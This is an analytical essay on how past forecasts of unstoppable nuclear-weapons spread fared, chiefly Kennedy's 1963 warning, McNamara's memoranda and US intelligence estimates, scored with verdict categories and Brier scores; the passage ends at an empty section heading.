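# Past forecasts that a dangerous technology's spread was unstoppable and how they fared

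## What a forecast of unstoppable spread claims, and how to score it

Since 1945, officials, scientists and technologists have repeatedly predicted that a dangerous technology would spread to more countries, groups or people whatever anyone did to stop it. The best-known forecasts were about nuclear weapons. Others were about strong encryption, internet content, chemical and biological weapons, human cloning and armed drones, and many people now make a similar claim about the race to build more capable AI. Some forecasts came true, some failed badly, and quite a few are worded so loosely that it is hard to tell.

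Before scoring a forecast of unstoppable spread, we need to know what would have made it wrong. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator wrote that, as nuclear weapons become cheaper, "there will be new nuclear states unless new policies increase this cost". Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, quotes the line in a critique of how American experts think about nuclear weapons. The forecast gives no date, list of countries or number, so one new nuclear state in the next two centuries would bear it out. If none appeared, the two economists could answer that some policy must have raised the cost.

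### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of spread has at least five parts that can turn out right or wrong: the technology, who gets it, by when, how many new holders count as "spread", and any condition attached to the forecast.

Whether a forecast was right can depend on exactly how it defines the technology. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but declared itself a nuclear weapon state only in 1998. A forecast of "an Indian bomb by 1980" is therefore right if one test explosion counts as having a bomb, but wrong if a declared arsenal is required. It is just as hard to decide which countries count as having had the technology. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and all three gave them up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists them among the countries that disarmed, but leaves them out of its count of countries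 that went nuclear.

The clearest errors in these forecasts are about dates. Five days before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, found that forecasters repeatedly misjudged when countries would build the weapon, although every country that built it had been on the lists of suspects. The lists also included many countries that never built one, so this success is less impressive than it sounds.

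A conditional forecast, such as one that a technology will spread "unless we act", commits its author only to what happens if nobody acts. If people do act, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because it hasn't been tested.

Many forecasts also treat capability as if it were possession. Capability is having the technical and financial means to build something, whether or not one builds it. CSIS's *Will Nuclear Weapons Make A Comeback?* described Iran as a country that had the capabilities for a nuclear weapon but did not seem to be developing one. A forecaster who counts every capable country as a future nuclear state leaves out the decision to build. Yusuf attributes part of the excessive pessimism of the early Cold War to an emphasis on technology when intent mattered more. Pelopidas thinks the word "proliferation" encourages this mistake because it comes from biology, where it describes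 cells multiplying by division, a process that involves no political choice.

Spread (horizontal proliferation) is also different from a race between leaders (vertical proliferation), in which those who already have a technology build more of it or better versions of it. In 1957 an American estimate put the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles at up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual figure was four. That forecast was about the race, and it would have been just as wrong if ten more countries had built the bomb in the meantime. To stop spread, the holders have to keep the technology from outsiders or persuade them not to want it, whereas a race stops only if the rivals restrain themselves.

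### What "unstoppable" can mean

People use the word for at least three claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The easiest reading to satisfy is that some spread will happen whatever anyone does, so a single new holder is enough to make the forecast right. The Center counts five nuclear states by 1964 and five more over the following forty years, so the forecasters of nuclear spread were right on this reading.

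A more demanding claim is that no one can keep the technology to a few holders, and the same history counts against it. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. That is well short of the fifteen to twenty-five that President Kennedy warned of in 1963. But the claim can be tested only if the forecaster says how many holders count as "a few". Pelopidas describes two looser versions that are common among experts. In one, policy can change the speed of the increase but never its direction. In the other, the trend comes in waves, with pauses and even reversals between them. The wave version is very hard to refute, since its supporters can treat any quiet decade as a pause.

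The remaining claim is that the technology could be stopped, but no one will choose to do what that requires. Brito and Intriligator come close to this claim. They accept that policy could make the bomb more expensive, and would only have to add that no government will bother. The relevant evidence is what governments were willing to spend, promise or give up.

A technology may also stay rare because hardly anyone wants it. The forecast that it would spread was then wrong, but that is poor evidence that barriers work. So it matters why a technology stayed rare, as well as whether it did.

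### Scoring forecasts that give probabilities

When a forecaster states probabilities, there is a standard way to mark them. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

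Suppose a forecaster gives each of eight countries a 90 percent chance of building a nuclear weapon by some date, and two of them build one. Those two add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each, and the other six add (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each. The total is 4.88, for an average of 0.61 per country. A second forecaster who gave every country a 25 percent chance would score (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8, or about 0.19.

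| Forecast for the eight countries | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100 percent for each ("unstoppable", taken literally) | 0.75 |
| 90 percent for each | 0.61 |
| 50 percent for each | 0.25 |
| 25 percent for each | 0.19 |
| 90 percent for the two that build, 10 percent for the other six | 0.01 |

The rival did well by matching the base rate, which is how often something happened across a set of comparable cases. If a share r of the countries build the weapon and the forecaster gives each country a probability of q, the score is r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q². The score is lowest when q equals r, where it is r(1 − r), here 0.25 × 0.75. To get a lower score, a forecaster has to distinguish the countries that are likely to build the weapon from those that aren't, as the forecaster in the last row does.

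Brier devised the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a rule that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they believed. His version adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and halving it gives the version used here. In his worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's scale, better than the 0.42 for someone who said 30 percent every time (about 0.10 and 0.21 after halving). The forecaster did better by distinguishing the wet days from the dry ones. Brier admitted that forecasters don't know the true frequency in advance and have to estimate it from past records. The Weather Bureau had plenty of records, but someone forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1960 had only four cases.

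The 0.25 in the middle of the table is a useful benchmark because anyone can earn it by answering 50 percent to every question. Many professionals do worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners, found an average score of 0.280. Statements that the officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, so they are much better evidence about intuition than about the quality of finished government estimates.

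Even a correctly computed score can mislead. Adding forty countries that nobody suspected, each with a forecast of zero, would lower the first forecaster's score from 0.61 to about 0.10 without showing any more insight. The eight countries are also not eight separate tests. If one treaty or alliance kept six of them from building, the forecaster made one large mistake that the formula counts six times.

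### Why most famous forecasts resist a score

The formula can score a forecast only if it gives a probability, a date and a checkable event, and most famous forecasts lack at least one of these. Even a forecast with all three is hard to judge on its own. If a general gives himself a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a long run of such judgments can show which.

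The best account of the difficulty of scoring forecasts is *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an essay Abbot Smith wrote for his CIA colleagues around 1969. Smith tried to work out a "batting average" for National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, but gave up. The agencies had produced about 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 separate judgments. He guessed that the great majority of these judgments were correct, but thought this meant little because most were too easy. Many others could not be checked. For example, the agencies might predict how other countries would respond to an action that the United States then did not take.

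Vague wording made the estimates even harder to score. If an estimate puts the number of Soviet missiles at 500 and the true number is 510, most people would call it right, but Smith could not say how large the error would have to be to make it wrong. By convention, the agencies used "probable" to mean a chance of about 60 or 65 percent, and "possible" to mean only that something was not out of the question. An estimate from March 1953 described a Soviet thermonuclear test as possible by mid-1955, and the test took place in August 1953. Smith accepted that this estimate could be counted as a success, because the test came before mid-1955, or as a failure, because a reader would have expected more time.

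Readers ignored such shades of wording anyway. The estimate of 19 September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba never stated outright that Moscow would "probably" not send them. Robert Kennedy later said it had ruled them out "without reservation". Smith disputed that reading but conceded that the tone of the whole paper had pointed that way, so the exact wording of an old forecast may not be enough to defend it.

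He also observed that senior readers judged the whole output by the two or three estimates that made the strongest impression on them. Pelopidas finds the same habit in the history of nuclear forecasts, arguing that experts remember the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by abstaining. Smith makes a similar mistake when he defends his colleagues by listing the important Soviet weapons that appeared and showing that estimates had predicted nearly all of them. We can't tell from that list how many predicted weapons never appeared. Collections of famous forecasts are also selective. Forecasts become famous for being striking, so the share of famous ones that failed is not a base rate for forecasts in general.

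### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts fail because people react to them. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) discusses an example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe him and use their land for other things, so the glut never happens. Buck's test was whether the prediction would have turned out differently if its author had kept it private. Harel's test is stricter, requiring that people react to the content of the prediction and that their reaction be enough to make it false.

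A forecast about a dangerous technology is self-defeating if it fails because it moved people to prevent what it predicted. The wheat case is slightly different, because the growers were protecting their incomes and had no wish to prove the economist wrong. Governments that try to stop a weapon from spreading do want the forecast to fail. They also can't believe it as unconditionally as the growers did, since they must think it will come true only if they do nothing.

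Alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons plausibly helped limit it after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Nicholas Miller argues that only India built an arsenal in response, in significant part because the United States saw the danger of a chain reaction of proliferation and worked to stop it. This is evidence that alarm led to action, but it doesn't show that any particular published forecast did. Showing that would require evidence that officials believed the forecast and acted because of it.

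If a warning prompted the effort that stopped a technology's spread, the warning was useful, but its claim that the spread was unstoppable was still wrong. The same outcome would not contradict a forecast that the technology would spread unless people acted.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because it changes how people behave. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he used a bank run as an illustration. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that claims that an Iranian bomb would inevitably lead to others could have this effect by giving Iran's neighbours an excuse to build their own. This is a concern about what might happen, not a documented case.

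### Four verdicts

Since so few forecasts of spread come with probabilities, a coarser scale has to do for most of them:

- Came true: the spread happened roughly on the scale and by the date that the forecaster gave.
- Came true in part: some parts held and others missed, as when the right country builds the weapon in the wrong decade.
- Failed: the date passed, or on any fair reading enough time passed, without the predicted spread. Self-defeating forecasts belong here, with the reason noted.
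- Cannot be judged: the forecast has no checkable event or no usable date, or its condition never arose.

A forecast that gives a deadline has to be scored against it, because no forecast of spread can fail if its date can be postponed indefinitely. Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel, in a remark quoted by the History News Network, suggested that Kennedy's figure of up to 25 nuclear states might prove "premature, not wrong" if Washington failed to help Ukraine defend itself. They may be right, but their claim is a new forecast with a new condition.

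The verdict on a forecast covers whether it came true, and the forecaster's reasoning is judged separately. In 1951 American analysts began to predict Soviet heavy bombers after the sighting of a single aircraft, the so-called Type 31, which nobody saw again. Soviet heavy bombers did arrive in 1954.

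## Kennedy's 1963 warning and how its numbers were made

On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether, after years of failed talks in Geneva, he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. According to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project, Kennedy said that his hopes had dimmed, but that he kept working for a treaty because he feared what would happen without one. He said that "unless we are successful" the number of nuclear powers might rise from four to ten by 1970, and to "15 or 20" five years later. He then pictured a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons", and called that the greatest possible danger.

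These figures are all totals that include the four countries that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France). Ten powers in 1970 therefore meant six new ones, and 25 meant 21. Retellings often mistake the totals for counts of new powers. Yusuf, for instance, has Kennedy predicting 15 to 25 new nuclear states, which would make the total 19 to 29 and exaggerate an already large error.

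Kennedy also had a reason to choose alarming numbers, because he was arguing for a test ban treaty. The Soviet Union had accepted inspections in principle, but the two sides still disagreed about how many there should be, and any treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Even so, his worry about the spread of nuclear weapons seems to have been real. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) lists checking that spread among his central motives for seeking a test ban, and he had been giving similar figures since before he took office.

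### From a list of able countries to a forecast

The reasoning behind such numbers was simple. Forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb, assumed that countries that could would, and then allowed for the list to grow as bombs became cheaper. The expected number of nuclear states at some future date is

N = N₀ + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where N₀ is the number of states that already have the bomb, aᵢ is the chance that country i is able to build one by that date, and dᵢ is the chance that it does so if it is able. Most of the work went into estimating aᵢ. If every dᵢ is 1, a list of able countries becomes a forecast of nuclear states.

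The most systematic list came from the National Planning Association, a private research body in Washington. Its 1960 study, *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control*, used measures of technology and industry to identify countries that could build a bomb. According to Yusuf, it found twelve that could produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, France, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. Eight more, including Australia and Poland, had the money and the political will but too few trained people. Another six, including Brazil and South Africa, had the technical capacity but not the money.

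Adding the twelve to the three powers that had the bomb before France gives 15. The next eight bring the total to 23, and the last six to 29. Kennedy's figures fall in the same range, though that may be a coincidence.

The list was a poor guide to who would build the bomb. Seven countries have joined the original three nuclear powers since the start of 1960. Of these, France, China and India were among the twelve, and South Africa was in the group that lacked money. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are in none of the groups as Yusuf gives them. Czechoslovakia and East Germany were among the twelve, although neither could have built a bomb without Moscow's consent. Measures of industry could not reflect a Soviet veto or how badly Israel wanted the weapon.

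Denis Healey, a British Labour politician who later became defence secretary, supplied the assumption that countries able to build atomic weapons would do so. In a pamphlet of March 1960 he wrote that so far "no country has resisted the temptation" to make them once it had the physical means. He was generalising from four countries, and because all four were leading victors of the Second World War, they were weak evidence of what Belgium or Sweden would do.

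The claim was doubtful even then. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated when each of ten countries would be able to build a bomb. Their date for Canada was 1957, but Canada had not built one. Healey could have answered that Canada was not yet physically able because it had no plant for separating plutonium, but Canada could have built a plant if it had wanted a bomb. If a country counts as able only once it has everything a weapons programme needs, Healey's rule is nearly circular, because it applies mainly to countries that have already decided to build bombs.

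Kennedy made the argument on television on 13 October 1960, in his third debate with Richard Nixon. He said there were indications that "10, 15, or 20 nations will have a nuclear capacity", including China, by the end of the next presidential term in 1964. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reproduces the remark. Kennedy attributed the change to "new inventions" but did not name any. "Capacity" could mean having the bomb or only being able to build it. Burr's *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010) restates the forecast as up to 20 new nuclear weapons states, which assumes that capacity meant having weapons and treats Kennedy's total as the number of additional countries.

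### McNamara's two papers

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the 1963 figures to a secret memorandum that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent Kennedy on 12 February 1963 (Burr dates it 16 February). The memorandum was the second version of a paper on how nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban.

In the first version, from July 1962, McNamara thought that as many as 16 countries would be able to build and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years, but he did not expect all of them to do so. According to Burr, he thought China, Israel, India and Sweden were likely to go ahead, and possibly South Africa. He thought a Chinese bomb might put pressure on Japan and Australia to build their own. He also saw pressure on West Germany and Italy, which he thought a shared NATO nuclear force could relieve.

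By February 1963 the forecast had fallen from 16 countries to eight, because only eight were thought able to test a device within six years. Lavoy summarises the revised forecast as a warning that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and that many others could follow soon after as the cost fell "by a factor of 2 to 5 times".

Even if all eight had built the bomb, the total would have been 12 in 1973. Kennedy's "15 or 20" for 1975 therefore depends on the cheaper bombs and the further countries expected to follow. McNamara argued in 1962 that the spread of nuclear reactors would bring many more countries within reach of a bomb during the 1970s, and that unrestricted testing would let them improve their designs and cut costs. A ban on all tests would slow this down. It would also leave a new nuclear state unsure whether its bomb worked, unless an existing power gave it a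 detailed design.

McNamara's 1963 table also had a column for motivation, which affects dᵢ in the formula. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, was rated "moderate to high" but was more than ten years from a first test, while Canada, a year or two away, was rated "very low". For East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, the entry was only that the Soviet Union prohibited it. None of this reached the public. Yusuf points out that Kennedy gave no hint in his statement that some of these countries wanted the bomb far more than others, and he thinks this made independent experts more fearful.

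### The intelligence estimate of June 1963

Three months after the press conference, the American intelligence agencies addressed the same question in a secret National Intelligence Estimate covering the next ten years. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), usually called NIE 4-63, reached a much calmer conclusion than Kennedy's. Yet it listed as many capable countries as McNamara had, with eight besides France and the three older powers having the money and skill to build and deliver nuclear weapons within that time.

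They believed that only China had started a weapons programme. Israel would probably try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it. The other six had kept to peaceful work, and the analysts looked at what was holding each of them back:

- India was unlikely to authorise a bomb while Nehru remained prime minister, and did not want to divert money from its economic and military plans.
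- Japan's reluctance ran so deep that the analysts thought a programme unlikely within the decade.
- Sweden's government had several times said it was about to decide, then put the decision off. The analysts would not guess which way it would go.
- Canada could easily have built a bomb, but all its political parties opposed one.
- Italy would need a radical change in national sentiment.
- West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. It also faced public opposition at home and the risk of provoking the Soviet Union.

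The analysts generally thought that politics and military needs would probably matter more than differences in wealth or technical skill, and they expected no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. But in their 1957 estimate, included in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), the agencies had thought it nearly certain that a growing number of countries would obtain nuclear weapons over the following decade.

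NIE 4-63 never defined "widespread", and it warned that the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if the restraints failed, because several countries were bringing their civil programmes close to the point where building a bomb would take little more work. Still, a reader in 1963 would have expected one or two new nuclear states rather than ten.

The analysts also estimated the cost of a bomb, which helps in judging McNamara's argument about cheaper weapons. A minimum programme, making one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year after that. If the first sum had fallen by McNamara's factor of two to five, it would have been $28–90 million, which a medium-sized country could easily have afforded.

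A programme to build a serious arsenal, making 15 to 30 bombs a year, would cost $600–700 million before its first test. France had already spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it connected with weapons, and the analysts expected its nuclear force to take 40 to 60 percent of its defence budget in the late 1960s. They thought such sums would put off most European states, which would see little use in a token force. A cheap, crude bomb was much more useful to a country like Israel, whose aims were local, than to Italy or West Germany, so I doubt a lower price would have made all eight countries equally keen.

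The estimate was roughly right about the date of China's first test, but for the wrong reason. The analysts thought a test was possible in early 1964 and more likely late that year or afterwards. They based this on photographs of what they took to be a small plutonium-producing reactor. China tested on 16 October 1964, but its device used highly enriched uranium. Yusuf recounts that this surprised American intelligence agencies, which had not expected China to have the material ready until 1966 at the earliest.

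### Two different lists of eight

Lavoy and Yusuf both list McNamara's eight countries as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Censors had removed the names from Lavoy's copy of NIE 4-63, and he presumed it listed the same eight. The text now available has Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

Oddly, McNamara's table, which Lavoy reprints, matches the intelligence estimate, NIE 4-63. Apart from France, which had already tested, the table shows eight countries that could test within six years. They are the same eight as in the estimate, with the same waiting times. The table lists Australia's waiting time as "unclear" and omits South Africa.

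I suspect the list in Lavoy's text comes from McNamara's discussion of motives. In 1962 McNamara named China, Israel, India, Sweden and possibly South Africa as candidates, and saw pressures on Japan, Australia, West Germany and Italy. Without Italy, those are the eight countries on Lavoy's list. If so, the table lists eight countries that could test soon, while Lavoy lists eight that might have had a reason to want the bomb. The choice of list affects the forecast's score, because South Africa did build nuclear weapons, while Canada and Italy did not.

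### How many nuclear states there were

The count depends on how one treats Israel, India and South Africa.

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen found that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion made the basic decisions in 1962 and that Israel began building its arsenal in 1967. Burr (2012) follows this account in *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities*. The broad count below includes Israel from 1967. The strict count covers only countries that have tested a device and openly claimed nuclear weapons, so it excludes Israel.

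India called its May 1974 test peaceful, and Burr notes that India didn't decide to produce nuclear weapons until years later. The broad count includes India from 1974, and the strict count includes it from its declaration in 1998.

South Africa began a crash programme in 1973 and, by Lavoy's account, made six bombs before ending the programme in 1989 and dismantling them. It had no bomb by 1975 and has none now, so the table's totals do not include it, but it does count among the countries that have built the bomb.

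| Date | Broad count | Strict count | New in the broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1963 | 4 | 4 | |
| End of 1964 | 5 | 5 | China |
| End of 1970 | 6 | 5 | Israel |
| End of 1975 | 7 | 5 | India |
| October 2026 | 9 | 8 | Pakistan and North Korea |

The choice of rule changes the total by at most two, which is small next to the gap between these totals and Kennedy's.

| Forecast | Total forecast | Actual total, broad (strict) | Verdict |
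|---|---|---|---|
| Planning study, 1960: twelve countries able within five years | 15 by 1965, if all twelve built | 5 (5) | Cannot be judged as a forecast of possession |
| Healey, 1960: able countries build | No number or date | – | Failed, if read as a forecast |
| Kennedy, 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 (5) | Failed, though right about China |
| Kennedy, 1963, for 1970 | 10 | 6 (5) | Failed |
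| Kennedy, 1963, for 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 (5) | Failed |
| Kennedy, 1963, for some time in the 1970s | 15, 20 or 25 | At most 8, even with South Africa | Failed |
| McNamara, 1963, for 1973 | 12, if all eight built | 6 (5) | Came true in part |
| NIE 4-63, for mid-1973 | No "widespread proliferation" | 6 (5) | Came true |

The world has still not reached the ten nuclear powers that Kennedy feared by 1970. Ten countries have built the bomb, but no more than nine have had it at once, because South Africa gave up its weapons before North Korea had any.

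Kennedy's 1960 remark might be more accurate if "capacity" meant only the ability to build a bomb, depending on what counts as ability. By Beaton and Maddox's dates, Canada could build a bomb by the end of 1964, and India and China possibly could. With the four existing powers, that makes five to seven countries, still short of ten. The total reaches 12 only if it includes every country that NIE 4-63 judged able to develop a nuclear force within the next decade, which is a very loose way to read a forecast for 1964.

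The condition in the 1963 warning is a bigger problem for judging the forecast. Kennedy said "unless we are successful", referring to a test ban, and less than five months later he got a partial one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground. If the treaty counts as success, Kennedy's forecast never applied and the right verdict is "cannot be judged".

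I don't think the limited test ban treaty counts as the one Kennedy was hoping for. The negotiations he described that evening were stuck on the number of inspections, which were meant to detect underground tests, so he was hoping for a ban on all tests. He never got one. McNamara had told him in 1962 that a ban on atmospheric tests would do less than a full ban to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford report that some of Kennedy's advisers doubted whether the limited treaty could check the spread at all, but thought it "worth a try". China and France refused to sign it.

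On this reading the condition held, since the effort to ban all tests failed, but the predicted spread did not happen. It is hard to see what could have proved the forecast wrong if "successful" also covered everything governments later did to stop the spread, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the forecast would then be about half a century of policy rather than one treaty.

### Scoring McNamara's eight

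McNamara's table is the most informative of these forecasts because it separates what countries could do from what they wanted to do. The rows below show the eight countries it listed as able to test within six years, with their outcomes on the broad count.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | Built by the end of 1973? | Built by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Yes (1964) | Yes |
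| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No | No |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Yes (1967) | Yes |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No | No |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No | No |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | No | Yes (1974) |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No | No |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No | No |

Two of the eight countries had the bomb by the end of 1973, and a third, India, had it less than five months later. On the list in Lavoy's text, two of the eight also had it by 1973, but the total to date is four because that list includes South Africa. On either list, at least half of the countries have never built a bomb. The five in the table that never did have had some sixty years to use the ability that American officials saw in them, which is very hard to reconcile with Healey's rule.

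A Brier score, where lower is better, shows how much the motivation column improved the forecast. Someone who assumed that every country able to build nuclear weapons would have them, and so gave all eight a 100 percent chance, would score 0.75 for 1973. McNamara gave no probabilities, so his words have to be roughly converted into numbers. If "high" means 90 percent, "moderate to high" 70, "moderate" and "unclear" 50, "low" 20 and "very low" 5, ignoring the notes about China, the squared errors add up to 0.685, an average of about 0.09. That is also better than the 0.19 from giving every country the base rate of 25 percent.

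With no time limit, the same translation has an error score of 0.16, compared with 0.63 for a forecast that all eight countries were certain to build a bomb. India accounts for half of the 0.16. McNamara rated India's motivation low but added that it depended on China, which tested its first bomb the following year.

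## How accurate forecasts of nuclear spread were

McNamara's table did well because it recorded what governments wanted as well as what they could build. From 1957 the American intelligence agencies tried to judge both in a series of secret estimates. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored 199 judgments from the estimates made between 1957 and 1966 and found close to 80 percent right. The agencies were right about half the time in 1957 and 1958, and about seven times in eight from 1960.

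### What Miller counted

In most of these judgments, analysts assessed whether a country was seeking nuclear weapons or would decide to seek them, usually within ten years. Miller checked each judgment against an existing record of which countries pursued the bomb and when. A prediction that a country would pursue it therefore counts as right even if the country gave up before building anything. A high score does not show that the agencies could predict which countries would end up with a bomb.

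In the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, Miller counts a judgment as right if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened in the stated time, or if it gave worse than even odds and the event did not happen. He left out statements that a country "could" or "might" go nuclear because nothing could prove them wrong. He counted 54 of these (his yearly figures add up to 55), about a fifth of all the judgments about intentions.

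The agencies mostly gave odds in words, so Miller had to convert them into numbers. He put most judgments at 0, 20, 75, 95 or 100 percent. The 50 judgments at 75 percent were presumably worded "probably". If so, he took the word to mean higher odds than the 60 or 65 percent that Smith gave as the convention. Overall, 62 percent of those 50 came true, which is close to Smith's figures, but this average combines a rate of 35 percent in 1957–58 with 76 percent afterwards.

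| Year of estimate | Testable judgments | Too vague to test | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 18 | 6 | 38.9% |
| 1958 | 25 | 8 | 56.0% |
| 1960 | 36 | 10 | 91.7% |
| 1961 | 32 | 7 | 81.3% |
| 1963 | 27 | 9 | 85.2% |
| 1964 and 1966 together | 61 | 15 | about 87% |

The early errors were mostly false alarms. In 1957–58 the agencies predicted 32 times that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, and they were right 43.8 percent of the time. For example, they predicted in the 1957 estimate that Japan would start a weapons programme within a decade, according to Yusuf. In 1960–66 they made 51 such predictions and were right 84.3 percent of the time. The share of correct predictions that a country would not pursue nuclear weapons also rose, from 63.6 to 87.6 percent.

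In 1957–58, the agencies did worse than if they had always predicted that a country would not pursue the bomb. By Miller's counts, they were right 49 percent of the time, while always predicting "no" would have been right 58 percent of the time. In 1960–66 they did much better, with 87 percent right compared with 64 percent for always predicting "no".

The agencies also became much better at knowing when to be sure. Of the 14 events they treated as certain in 1957–58, six happened. Of the 31 they treated as certain in 1960–66, 29 happened. Miller's counts give a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.38 for the first period and 0.12 for the second. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

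Officials often make confident predictions that turn out to be false alarms. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the most recent large scoring exercise, Jeffrey Friedman found this tendency in more than 60,000 judgments about security questions in general. By 1960–66, the nuclear estimates had largely lost this tendency. Of the 21 judgments from those years that were wrong, 13 were missed cases and eight were false alarms.

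### Why the estimates improved

Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from their early failures. In 1960 the CIA reviewed its 1958 estimate in what it called a validity study. Forecasts improved most for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.52 to 0.065. For other countries the gain was small and statistically uncertain. In the 1950s the agencies had raised at least two false alarms about each of Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. In the 1960s their forecasts for all seven were much more accurate.

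He also tests other explanations for the jump in accuracy. The jump had happened by 1960, while Eisenhower was still president, so it can't be explained by Kennedy's and Johnson's greater concern about stopping the spread, the 1963 test ban or the NPT. It also came before an official review in January 1961 of the failure to detect Israel's programme in time, which called for more reporting on the motives of possible nuclear states. The agencies had not simply become more optimistic, because their predictions that a country would pursue the bomb improved even more than their predictions of restraint.

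New senior staff don't seem to explain the improvement either. Of the thirteen members of the board that supervised the estimates, eight in 1958 had served in 1957, and the figure was still eight in 1960. The share of correct judgments rose from 56 percent in 1958 to 92 percent in 1960. Miller has no such figures for junior analysts, who may have mattered more.

The Corona spy satellites fit the timing of the improvement better, since the United States introduced them in mid-1959. But the nuclear sites they photographed were in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while much of the improvement came in judgments about American allies. A photograph of a reactor also rarely shows what a government intends to do with the plutonium.

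In both 1957 and 1963, a quarter of the agencies' judgments were too vague to test, which suggests that they did not raise their score by committing themselves less often. Predictions with a deadline shorter than the usual ten years were more often wrong, but adjusting for this only reduces the estimated improvement from 40 to 35 percentage points.

Miller explains a single jump between 1958 and 1960 by a fairly persuasive process of elimination, but a lot can change in two years. Marking a country as a target also brings it more attention, and the effect of that attention is hard to tell apart from learning. The 199 judgments are also not all independent tests, because about half of them concern West Germany, Japan, India, China, Sweden and Canada, and an analyst who has once understood Japan can be right about it in every later estimate.

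The record of who pursued the bomb is also open to dispute, because it is often unclear when, or even whether, a government decided to seek one. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan raised problems of this kind about statistical work on nuclear spread in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009). Argentina, for example, secretly built a plant to enrich uranium, which suggests that it wanted a bomb. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, concludes that it probably never intended to build one, but other scholars disagree. To address this problem, Miller repeated his scoring with a rival record of who pursued the bomb, and the share of correct judgments in 1960–66 fell only slightly, to 82.7 percent.

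He also compared the agencies' reasoning about West Germany and Japan with later histories and found it mostly sound, so the high scores of the 1960s were not just luck. Analysts saw that West Germany would worry about the Soviet reaction and would prefer a shared force under American control. But they gave too much weight to its treaty promises, and in 1960 and 1961 they overlooked American opposition to a German bomb.

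By 1963, the government had much better secret forecasts than any the public heard. NIE 4-63 came too late to inform Kennedy's warning, but the estimates of 1960 and 1961 were already about as accurate. Kennedy's forecast was a total, while the estimates judged countries separately, so the two can't be scored the same way. Still, it would have been hard to reach 15 nuclear powers by adding up the secret judgments.

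### Candidate lists and chain reactions

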